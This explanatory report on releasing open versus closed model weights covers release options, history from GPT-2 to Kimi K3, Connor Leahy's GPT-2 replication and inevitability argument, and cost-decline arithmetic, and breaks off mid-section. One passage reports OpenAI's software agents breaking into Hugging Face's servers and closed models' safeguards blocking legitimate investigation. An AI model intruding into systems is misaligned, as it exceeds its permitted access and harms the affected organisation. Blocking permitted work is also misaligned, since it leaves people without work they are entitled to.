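# Open or Closed Weights: The Debate over Releasing Powerful Generative Models, and Whether Their Spread Is Inevitable

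## What is released when a model is released

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material on request; the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's developer must decide how much of it to give to outsiders, and the most important part is its weights, a very large file of numbers. Some developers publish this file for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and charge people to use the model. Researchers, companies and governments have argued about this choice since 2019, when the American company OpenAI held back a text generator named GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Much of the argument is about safety, money and power, and some is about whether the choice matters at all, given that somebody else may soon build a similar model and publish it.

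### The weights and what surrounds them

A language model works by arithmetic. It converts the text so far into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every word that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After enough repetitions the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, facts and style, though nobody can open the file and simply read those things off. ("Parameters" is another common word for weights.)

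GPT-2 illustrates how weights differ from the other things a developer might publish, because OpenAI released some parts and kept others. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, describes a model with 1.5 billion weights. To make it, OpenAI needed a dataset (the text of 8 million web pages), training code (the program that adjusts the weights) and a lot of computing power. It also wrote a technical paper on the method, and sampling code, which loads weights and uses them to generate text. OpenAI published the paper, the sampling code and the weights of a much smaller version, but kept the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

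A competent team with the paper knew roughly what to do, but still had to gather the text, write the training program and pay for the computing. The weights would have let it skip all of that. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so the saving has grown as models have become more expensive to develop. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

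A developer that keeps the weights private can still sell access to the model, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer sends text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receives only the answer.

AI Central's newsletter explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the weights file for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 at several hundred gigabytes. An ordinary home computer will not run a model that large, so although anyone can download published weights, only people who own or rent suitable machines can run them.

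### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have more options than releasing a model fully or keeping it closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays out a range of options based on releases between 2018 and 2022. These options differ in what an outsider can do with the model. The least is to query it, which means sending it requests. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training on a small set of new examples to change how the model behaves. Inspecting the internals means reading the weights and recording the numbers inside the model while it generates an answer. Retraining means building the model again from the start, perhaps with some of the data changed. The table follows Solaiman's range and adds a row for fine-tuning through an API from the newer list by Bengio and colleagues.

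| What the developer offers | Query | Fine-tune | Inspect internals | Retrain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully closed) | No | No | No | No | DeepMind's Gopher, as first announced |
| A website or app (hosted access) | By hand | No | No | No | Midjourney |
| An API | By program | No | No | No | GPT-3, as first offered |
| An API with fine-tuning | By program | On the developer's terms | No | No | GPT-5 |
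| Weights to download | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code (fully open) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | GPT-J |

The "No" entries are slightly overstated. A researcher with API access can send thousands of requests and learn things the developer never disclosed. Solaiman mentions that a testing tool from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, helped outsiders work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in this way. Still, the main division in the table comes at the download row, because in the rows above it every request passes through the developer's machines. Specialists call it structured access when outsiders use or examine a model on conditions the developer controls.

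Solaiman's range also includes staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, watching for misuse in between. The model moves down the table as the months pass, but the developer can lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

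Developers can also restrict access to people they approve. This works fairly well for a hosted service, because the developer can close an account. Solaiman points out that it works badly for a download, since an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague who never applied.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. An open-source model comes with the weights, the code and the information about the data that others need to study and rebuild it, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through a service.

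Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. In July 2026, Moonshot published the model's weights, a technical report and some of the software for running it (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is an open-source model, because Ai2 also publishes the training data and training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, classified the Kimi and OLMo families the same way. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

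Hardly any models count as open-source under a strict standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the required full account of the training data.

Licences further complicate judgements of how open a model is. Solaiman had counted BLOOM, which a community of over a thousand researchers built in public, as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues place it one step short of that because its licence restricts use. It is doubtful that such restrictions achieve much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's terms explicitly forbade.

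Most of the dispute over release concerns the weights alone, because someone who wants to misuse a model can do so with the weights and has little need of the dataset. Withholding the dataset mainly hinders scientists, for instance when they want to find out whether a model picked up some behaviour from particular texts.

### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or see what people do with them, and the debate over release centers on these two consequences.

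Suppose a company learns after launch that its model gives usable instructions for a dangerous procedure. If the model is closed-weight, the company can correct it on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version at once. If the weights are public, the company can publish a corrected file and ask people to switch, but it cannot remove the old file from computers that already have it. The people who want the dangerous instructions have the most reason to keep that file. Websites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can find a copy posted elsewhere.

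A company that withholds a model can therefore still publish it later, but it cannot undo a release. Withheld weights might still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

As for monitoring, a provider that runs the model itself can screen requests and cut people off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which discovered accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Had those people been running an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had nothing to look at. (If they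 had rented the model from a hosting firm, that firm might have noticed something, but the developer would have had no say in it.)

The same control can also hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

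### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Developers have moved back and forth along the range since 2019, and the main dates are these.

- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest version, with 117 million weights. It acknowledged that some other researchers were able to reproduce its results, and hoped to give the field more time to discuss the implications.
- May 2019: OpenAI adopted staged release. It published a version with 345 million weights and shared two larger ones with chosen partners. One consideration was that many others could already train a model as good as the 345-million version.
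- November 2019: OpenAI published the full GPT-2, nine months after the announcement. (What it learned from the delay is a separate matter.)
- 2020: OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, only through an API, and in September licensed it to Microsoft.
- 2021: EleutherAI published GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models along the lines of GPT-3 but much smaller, together with the Pile, the dataset behind them.
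- 2022: EleutherAI followed with GPT-NeoX-20B, whose 20 billion weights were still far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size the same year with OPT-175B, which it let researchers download.
- February 2023: Meta released LLaMA, the first entry in Lambert's list of key open-weight models.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of standard tests.
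- August 2025: OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- July and August 2026: Moonshot published Kimi K3, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published GLM-5.3. Of the ten releases that Lambert lists from January 2025 onward, nine are Chinese.

Closed models still lead open-weight ones, by a few months according to observers. Mozilla reported that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four. By mid-October closed models held the top eight, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

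### Who wants what

Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm people in Washington, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology firms responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories want governments to leave open weights largely unrestricted because they expect cheaper access, more competition, more control for customers and more people looking for flaws. Others take the same position because they worry about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent the mass concentration of power.

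Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI both signed, though they earn their money from closed models. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory safety tests rather than a ban. The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, because nobody can withdraw weights after release and misuse could be catastrophic. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, would go further and have developers publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can keep its risks in check.

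These camps agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. The signatories of the July letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They disagree with Amodei on how to respond and on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more.

People who hold either position assume that a developer's decision about release makes a difference. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI doubted this in early 2021. He argued that models like GPT-3 would become cheap commodities whatever any one group decided, so releasing one would mainly let more people study it.

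## Connor Leahy's argument that release decisions do not matter

In 2019, as a student, Leahy trained a copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind. The reason he gave is hard to reconcile with his 2021 argument. The episode was also an early test of how easily an outsider could copy a leading model.

### The student copy of GPT-2

In the spring of 2019, OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. Leahy, then a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours working on a replication, mostly in April and May. He had no funding and had taught himself machine learning in his free time, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account from that June. He had never worked with a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or with TPUs, Google's chips for training such networks. He paid €600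 to €800 for cloud services to gather the text and test his code.

The training run would have cost far more, but Google donated the hardware through a programme for researchers. Leahy later estimated its value at about $43,000, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with Leahy and others involved. Leahy had almost given up because his chips had too little memory for a model that size. Google's team then asked him for feedback on the hardware, learned what he was attempting and offered him a much larger cluster. A student who made a later copy of GPT-2 told Shevlane that Google wanted research papers that showed off its chips.

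Leahy thought that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80 per cent of what he needed, and he had to guess at the rest. He collected his own web pages, chose a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory, and picked values for settings that OpenAI had not disclosed. He then announced that he would publish the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", and posted a long essay defending the plan. He told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a big organisation hoarding information out of greed, and that the air of danger around GPT-2 had made it more tempting to copy.

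He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, giving the example of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to publish.

Leahy's mind was changed by Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to build a superintelligent system safely. Shlegeris conceded that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. He was thinking about much more powerful systems, which developers might one day rush to release before they knew them to be safe. He wanted other researchers to support OpenAI's delay because it was an early attempt to make caution normal. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that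 the existing custom was to publish everything and make fun of anyone who didn't, and that he had been part of the problem. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break a better norm.

The copy turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, Leahy compared it with the original on three standard collections of text and published the results in a short *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where N is the number of words predicted and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

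| Test | What the model has to predict | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | Words in Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage of fiction | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | Words in newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The copy's perplexity on LAMBADA was nearly thirteen times the original's. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had let test material leak into the training data, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and generated his sample texts with a half-trained version. Still, he thought these faults were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who had led development of a similar model at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right.

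Leahy still kept the model private. Someone might have used it as a starting point and saved a good deal of computing, and publishing it, whatever its quality, would have undermined what he now wanted to say about norms.

Leahy, an undergraduate, nearly replicated GPT-2, and two other students published a better copy in August, which supports the view that the model's spread was inevitable. But Leahy needed a company to give him the hardware, and he kept his copy private because of a conversation. If it had been as good as he first believed, that conversation would have kept a copy as capable as the original off the internet that July.

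### What he argued two years later

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in mid-2020. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat server for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 openly. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that the group had begun as something of a joke. By then CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, had offered the group hardware in exchange for an open model its customers could use.

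Leahy did not believe that publishing such a model would directly increase political polarisation. He said an adversary who wanted extremist text would find it much cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm, a group of people paid to post under false names. He attributed the commoditisation of GPT-3-type models to the "falling price of the production of convincing digital content". He considered this trend inevitable and said it "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". In his view, the most EleutherAI could do was to let people with few resources, especially academics, study these models, and to do its own safety research.

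This seems to reverse Leahy's position in 2019, when he thought one student's decision was important enough to set a precedent. He discussed the change in a podcast interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, a few months after the VentureBeat article. He still accepted the argument about norms, and thought he had behaved badly in 2019 by shaming people whose concerns were reasonable. But he no longer trusted OpenAI. He thought it had become far too commercial since GPT-3, and several of the people he most respected had left. A norm of giving a worried developer time is also less useful if the developer uses that time to sell access to the model.

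EleutherAI made the case at greater length, giving three reasons, in a blog post titled "Why Release a Large Language Model?" InfoQ (2021) attributed the post to Leahy in its July coverage of GPT-J.

The first was that some safety research needs the weights of a large model. This is especially true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. Small models are not always enough, because some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI also thought the first AI to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models. In that case, researchers could learn something useful from GPT-3-sized models while these were still fairly harmless.

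Second, EleutherAI thought that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple the method was. Anyone with enough money could now follow it. As evidence that well-funded organisations were doing so, the post named six other large models, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's Turing-NLG and China's Wudao 2.0. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to do over 99 per cent of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them if they could get it anyway.

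EleutherAI's last reason was that propaganda and other attacks on what people believe work because society is vulnerable to them, and delaying one tool does not fix that vulnerability. It considered troll farms and social media recommendation systems more serious threats that got too little attention. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop.

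### The argument, premise by premise

Together the interview and the blog post contain an argument with four premises.

1. The price of convincing digital content will keep falling whatever any one group does.
2. Other groups can build models like GPT-3, and they will.
3. The people who would do the most harm can pay for such a model, or have other means that serve them as well.
4. Poorer researchers cannot pay, so a release mainly changes what they can do.

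If all four are true, EleutherAI would prevent little harm by withholding a model and would help a good deal of research by publishing it. The blog post's argument also depends on models of GPT-3's size not being catastrophically dangerous in themselves.

Leahy's argument covers only the weights of a model whose recipe is already public. He expected releasing them to make a difference to researchers, which was the whole point of publishing. He also thought some decisions about publication mattered. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI did nearly all the damage by publishing a paper, and Leahy told Rutt that the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done was to show the world that scaling works.

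The second premise has good support from the other side of the debate. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, that secrecy could no longer protect the model, because motivated people could reproduce it from what OpenAI had already published.

EleutherAI's evidence about GPT-3 was weaker than the post suggested. Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG both came out before the GPT-3 paper, so the paper cannot have prompted them, and with 8.3 billion and 17 billion weights they were less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. Shevlane records that Nvidia and Microsoft also kept those weights private, so the models were not commodities, which suppliers will sell or give to anyone. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could, but its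 volunteers had not yet built one. The model they published in March 2021 had 2.7 billion weights, under 2 per cent of GPT-3's total, and Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that they were waiting for more chips. He said the computing behind their work was worth millions of dollars.

The first and third premises are also in tension. Leahy said that machine-written propaganda would do little harm because people in troll farms were cheaper, but he also said that the price of convincing content would keep falling. If he is right about the price, machine-written text will eventually become cheaper than troll farms, and his reason for expecting little harm will no longer hold. Open weights could well make that happen sooner, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying its developer.

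### "Eventually" is not "now"

Even if a capability is certain to spread, somebody's decision may determine whether it spreads this year or next. It is easier to see what follows from this with a little algebra. Suppose that a comparable open model would appear at date T without EleutherAI's help, and that EleutherAI publishes its own at an earlier date t. The release then makes a difference for a period of T − t. If the extra research is worth b per month and the extra misuse costs h per month, the net gain is

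(b − h) × (T − t).

If spread is inevitable and will happen soon, T − t is small, which reduces the benefit of a release as much as the harm. If a similar model would have come from someone else in six months, a release gives both academics and bad actors six extra months to use one. Inevitability therefore makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't determine whether to release. That depends on whether b is greater than h, which in turn depends on the third and fourth premises, about who uses the model and for what.

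The formula leaves out any effect that lasts beyond T. EleutherAI would say that such effects favour release, because early safety research might help later, when models are truly dangerous. But harm can last too, since a swindled pensioner does not get her money back when a second open model appears.

Inevitability can still play some role in the argument if "others will build it" means that others will build it and keep it, as Microsoft did with Turing-NLG. Rich organisations would then soon have the capability and academics never would, so a public release would give academics a great deal and add little to what rich organisations can already do. This is probably the best reading of what Leahy had in mind, since he described the alternative to release as "having everything locked inside industry labs". On this reading, though, the models become commodities only if somebody chooses to publish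 one, so the trend depends on what groups like EleutherAI do.

EleutherAI cited an estimate from OpenAI that it would take others about six months at best to replicate its work, and took this as a sign that delay was futile. Solaiman and colleagues thought a nine-month delay had been useful for GPT-2, because it gave OpenAI time to study risks as the models grew, other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. Leahy's side can reply that a delay achieves nothing unless people use the time. That seems fair, so the value of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do with it.

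### One group's decision and everyone's

A group can be right that its own restraint achieves little, even if a rule that every such group should publish has a large effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten groups could each publish a comparable model, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one group decides never to publish, the chance falls only to about 61 per cent, and that group may reasonably feel that it has given up a useful project for almost nothing.

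Now suppose that all ten adopt a norm of caution that cuts each group's chance of publishing to 1 per cent. The chance that anybody publishes drops to about 10 per cent. If instead all ten decide that spread is inevitable and they may as well go ahead, somebody is almost certain to publish, and the prediction comes true because they believed it. This can happen without any group being reckless, as long as each treats the behaviour of the other nine as fixed.

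Shlegeris had made roughly this point to Leahy in 2019, and something like it happened with the copies of GPT-2. The team behind Grover, Zellers's model, explained the release of its largest version partly by saying that others had already published similar models. Decisions to withhold models also influenced other developers. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models until OpenAI had published its own, although AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk.

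Shevlane found the same reasoning among researchers more generally. One doctoral student admitted that most of his work was potentially harmful, but said that if he didn't do it, someone else would. Researchers at Salesforce, who published a GPT-2-sized model in September 2019, had argued that scientists cannot restrain themselves because they cannot step outside the momentum of their own work. Shevlane called this justification for release arguably circular, since the scientists who supposedly could not hold back were the ones deciding whether to do so. He did not make this charge against EleutherAI. EleutherAI could cite other organisations' models as outside evidence, but its statement that keeping the technology from bad actors was "futile" is open to a similar complaint, because it was itself one of the few groups trying to make a GPT-3-type model available for anyone to download.

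The obvious reply is that some groups will break a norm against publishing. With a hundred capable groups instead of ten, even if each has only a 1 per cent chance of publishing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organisations had papers at a single AI conference in 2020, and that more than half of the papers came purely from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. EleutherAI's list included Chinese and South Korean models, whose makers had no particular reason to follow a norm that began in San Francisco.

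The strength of Leahy's argument therefore depends largely on how many groups can build the model. Students with a sponsor could build GPT-2. Shevlane estimates that GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing, so far fewer groups had to agree for restraint to work. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that high training costs gave a developer influence over how people used its model, and that a developer who uploaded the weights gave up that influence. When few groups can build a model, the self-fulfilling objection is strong and Leahy's argument is weak, but this reverses as the cost falls.

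### Poor academics and rich criminals

Leahy's argument works only if a published model makes a real difference to poorly funded university researchers but little difference to people who want to do harm. Both can be true only if those people have more money than the researchers or need the model less.

Some do. A government that runs disinformation campaigns can hire writers or train its own model. But Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers of GPT-2 into three tiers, and only the top one resembles the opponent that EleutherAI had in mind:

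- people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or merely curious;
- people with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build a harmful product such as a tool for spam;
- highly skilled and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

The middle tier is in much the same position as the academic. Its members can write software around a large model but could not train one, so published weights give them a model they could not have made themselves. They could pay for access through an API, but the provider can see what they are doing and cut them off.

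EleutherAI's answer was its estimate that the most dangerous 1 per cent do over 99 per cent of the damage, in which case it hardly matters what the middle tier can download. It offered that figure as an opinion and gave no data for it. What OpenAI had seen of GPT-2 gave it modest support. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but they found no clear sharing of malicious code, and most of those people understood little about the technology. The same team worried that the picture would change once somebody built an easy tool on top of a model, as had happened with face-swapping apps. (It could not observe the top tier well at all.)

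EleutherAI's descriptions of its own importance also fit poorly with the idea that its decisions barely mattered. On its website, EleutherAI writes that in its early years it provided access to large models "when almost none were public". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote, in a statement that a US senator's office published, that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had held back research, and that three of EleutherAI's models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when they appeared. If these accounts are right, EleutherAI's releases for a while gave researchers, and anyone else with the skill to use them, models they would otherwise have lacked.

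The comparison with Photoshop has a related flaw, because a person has to make each faked photograph, whereas a language model can keep producing text once someone has started it. In 2019 this was still more a worry than a fact, because GPT-2 could not reliably write convincing messages without a person checking them, but this part of the problem gets worse as models improve. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to a call for OpenAI to publish GPT-2, had already objected to the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself.

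None of this refutes the premise about bad actors. Propagandists and fraudsters may have had better options than GPT-3 in 2021, and academics may not have. But this claim is about particular people and a particular model, so somebody has to check it again for each new model.

### The limits, and what Leahy did next

EleutherAI did not intend the argument to cover every model. It said in the blog post that it would not publish a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with one quadrillion weights (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might be able to do.

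If the certainty that others will catch up were enough to justify a release, it would also justify releasing the giant model, since EleutherAI believed that others would build one by spending more money. Yet EleutherAI plainly thought that delaying a sufficiently dangerous system was worthwhile. Its case for release in 2021 depended mainly on its confidence that models like GPT-3 were safe enough, and it gave no rule for models between 175 billion and a quadrillion parameters. Size alone would have been a poor guide, since Leahy said he could not have predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do before OpenAI built it.

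EleutherAI's case for confidence also had a gap. It reasoned that models of this scale could not be world-endingly dangerous, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over the world. That is decent evidence about how GPT-3 behaves, but much weaker evidence about what people would do with the weights, because OpenAI had always kept them on its own servers.

In 2022 Leahy launched Conjecture, an AI safety company, which announced that it would not publish models by default but might make exceptions case by case. Some people saw this as a break with EleutherAI, but Conjecture replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. It also defended EleutherAI's earlier releases. It believed that the danger came from the knowledge that large language models were possible and improved predictably with scale, and that access to weights would help safety research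 more than it would hasten the arrival of dangerous AI.

The two positions are compatible. A group that thinks the main damage comes from revealing a new method has good reason to keep its own new methods secret, but little reason to withhold a copy of something already published. The emphasis did shift, however. Conjecture weighed the benefit of a release against its effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. This would be unnecessary if the trend continued regardless of releases, so Conjecture accepted that publishing weights might speed up the field.

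Leahy has since worked with ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. He could say that this too is consistent with his 2021 argument, which was about one group's restraint over one modest class of model, not a law that binds every developer of the most powerful systems. But his 2021 comments went beyond release. He told VentureBeat that whoever had the biggest computer would build the biggest and best model, that he saw no viable alternative, and that "there isn't really anything that can be done about it". He seems to have changed his mind on that last point, since a campaign for a ban assumes that something can be done.

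## Why a given capability gets cheaper and spreads

Leahy's first premise was that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whatever any one group did. GPT-2 itself is good evidence for him. In 2019 Google lent him hardware worth about $43,000 to train his copy. Five years later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. ("GPT-2 class" is a loose phrase that could mean one of the smaller versions, so the price of the largest probably fell by less than these two figures suggest.)

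Several things bring a capability within reach of more people, and only some of them behave like a steady trend.

### The routes to new hands

The simplest reason is hardware. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so training and running a model both get cheaper. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

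Better algorithms contributed as much to that result as better chips did. Researchers choose training text more carefully, waste less computing and find network designs that learn faster, so a later model can reach the same standard with less arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used less than a sixth of that for its V3 model of December 2024, but V3 scored higher, 133 against 126, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

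Published methods save a newcomer from repeating the search for what works. EleutherAI based the settings of GPT-NeoX-20B on those in the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to test alternatives at that size. Developers also reuse published datasets. Meta, for example, trained OPT-175B partly on text from EleutherAI's Pile.

Leahy and EleutherAI both relied on donated computing, which shifts the cost to a sponsor without reducing it. The sponsor could have refused, so these cases fit poorly with the idea that nobody can stop the trend.

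Finally, a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. This also saves a lot of work, but somebody has to build the better model first and let others use it.

### How long until a small budget is enough

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs C dollars today, and that the cost falls g-fold every year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. A group with a budget of B dollars can afford the model once C/gᵗ has fallen to B, and solving for t gives

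t = ln(C/B) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the computing cost of GPT-3 was $5.5 million and a university laboratory, or a gang of fraudsters, has $50,000. The cost would have to fall 110-fold before either could afford it. That would take about 4.3 years if the cost fell threefold each year, or about 2.6 years if it fell sixfold.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the cost divided by the budget, so large differences in money make only modest differences in time. A group with $500,000 would wait 2.1 years less than one with $50,000 at the threefold rate, and 1.3 years less at the sixfold rate. If GPT-3 had cost twice as much, the group with $50,000 would have waited less than eight months longer at the threefold rate.

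This estimate of how long a group must wait before it can train the model itself counts only the cost of computing. Staff, data and failed runs also cost money, so the true wait is longer. But it can be much shorter if a richer group publishes a model first, as Meta did for researchers with OPT-175B.

### How fast the cost falls

The rate g combines progress in methods with progress in chips. If better methods cut the necessary arithmetic threefold in a year, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much arithmetic as the year before, the cost falls 3.9-fold. Researchers disagree most about the rate of progress in methods, and their estimates differ widely.

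*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate is based on more than 200 results from models tested on datasets including WikiText and PTB. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead used a combined score from many benchmarks and produced higher estimates, which it describes as broadly consistent with earlier work.

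In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI arrived at a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He tracked the least computing that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. If he is right and chip prices stay the same, the group with $50,000 would wait 1.1 to 1.7 years.

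Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Predicting text well depends mainly on the first stage of training, in which developers train a model on enormous amounts of writing. Scher's scores also reflect post-training, a later stage that uses worked examples and practice problems and has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. He also looked at developers who were catching up, who know the target can be reached, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs. The higher estimates deserve some weight because catching up is how a capability spreads, although part of that speed depends on having a leader to follow.

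Estimates of progress also depend on which models are compared. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and 16 days later Alibaba released a version of its open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI gives them almost the same ECI score, 147 and 146, but estimates that xAI used about a hundred times as much computing, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Progress over time cannot explain a hundredfold difference between models released in the same month. The difference mostly reflects how efficiently each company worked and what it was trying to do. A trend line drawn from a model that used unusually large amounts of computing to one that used unusually little will therefore exaggerate the rate of progress.

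Threefold a year therefore looks like a cautious estimate of the recent rate of catching up. The true rate is probably higher, but nobody has measured it to within a factor of five.

### The best models move away

All of these estimates concern a fixed level of capability, but the leading developers keep making more capable models. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply slightly slower growth, 24-fold in 28 months.

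A university group with a fixed budget benefits from better methods, but so does the leading company. The group also gets somewhat more computing each year as chips improve, while the leader's computing, growing fivefold a year, increases 125-fold in three years. The group can therefore build models that would have been impressive a few years ago, but it falls further behind the best current ones. Leahy conceded as much in 2021, when he expected the best model to come from whoever had the biggest computer. His argument about commoditisation applies to GPT-3-type models once they are no longer the best, but it never showed that the best models would become commodities too.

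How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a poison remains just as useful to a poisoner after better models appear. With hacking, it matters a great deal how far the attacker's model lags behind, because the people defending the network may have a newer one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

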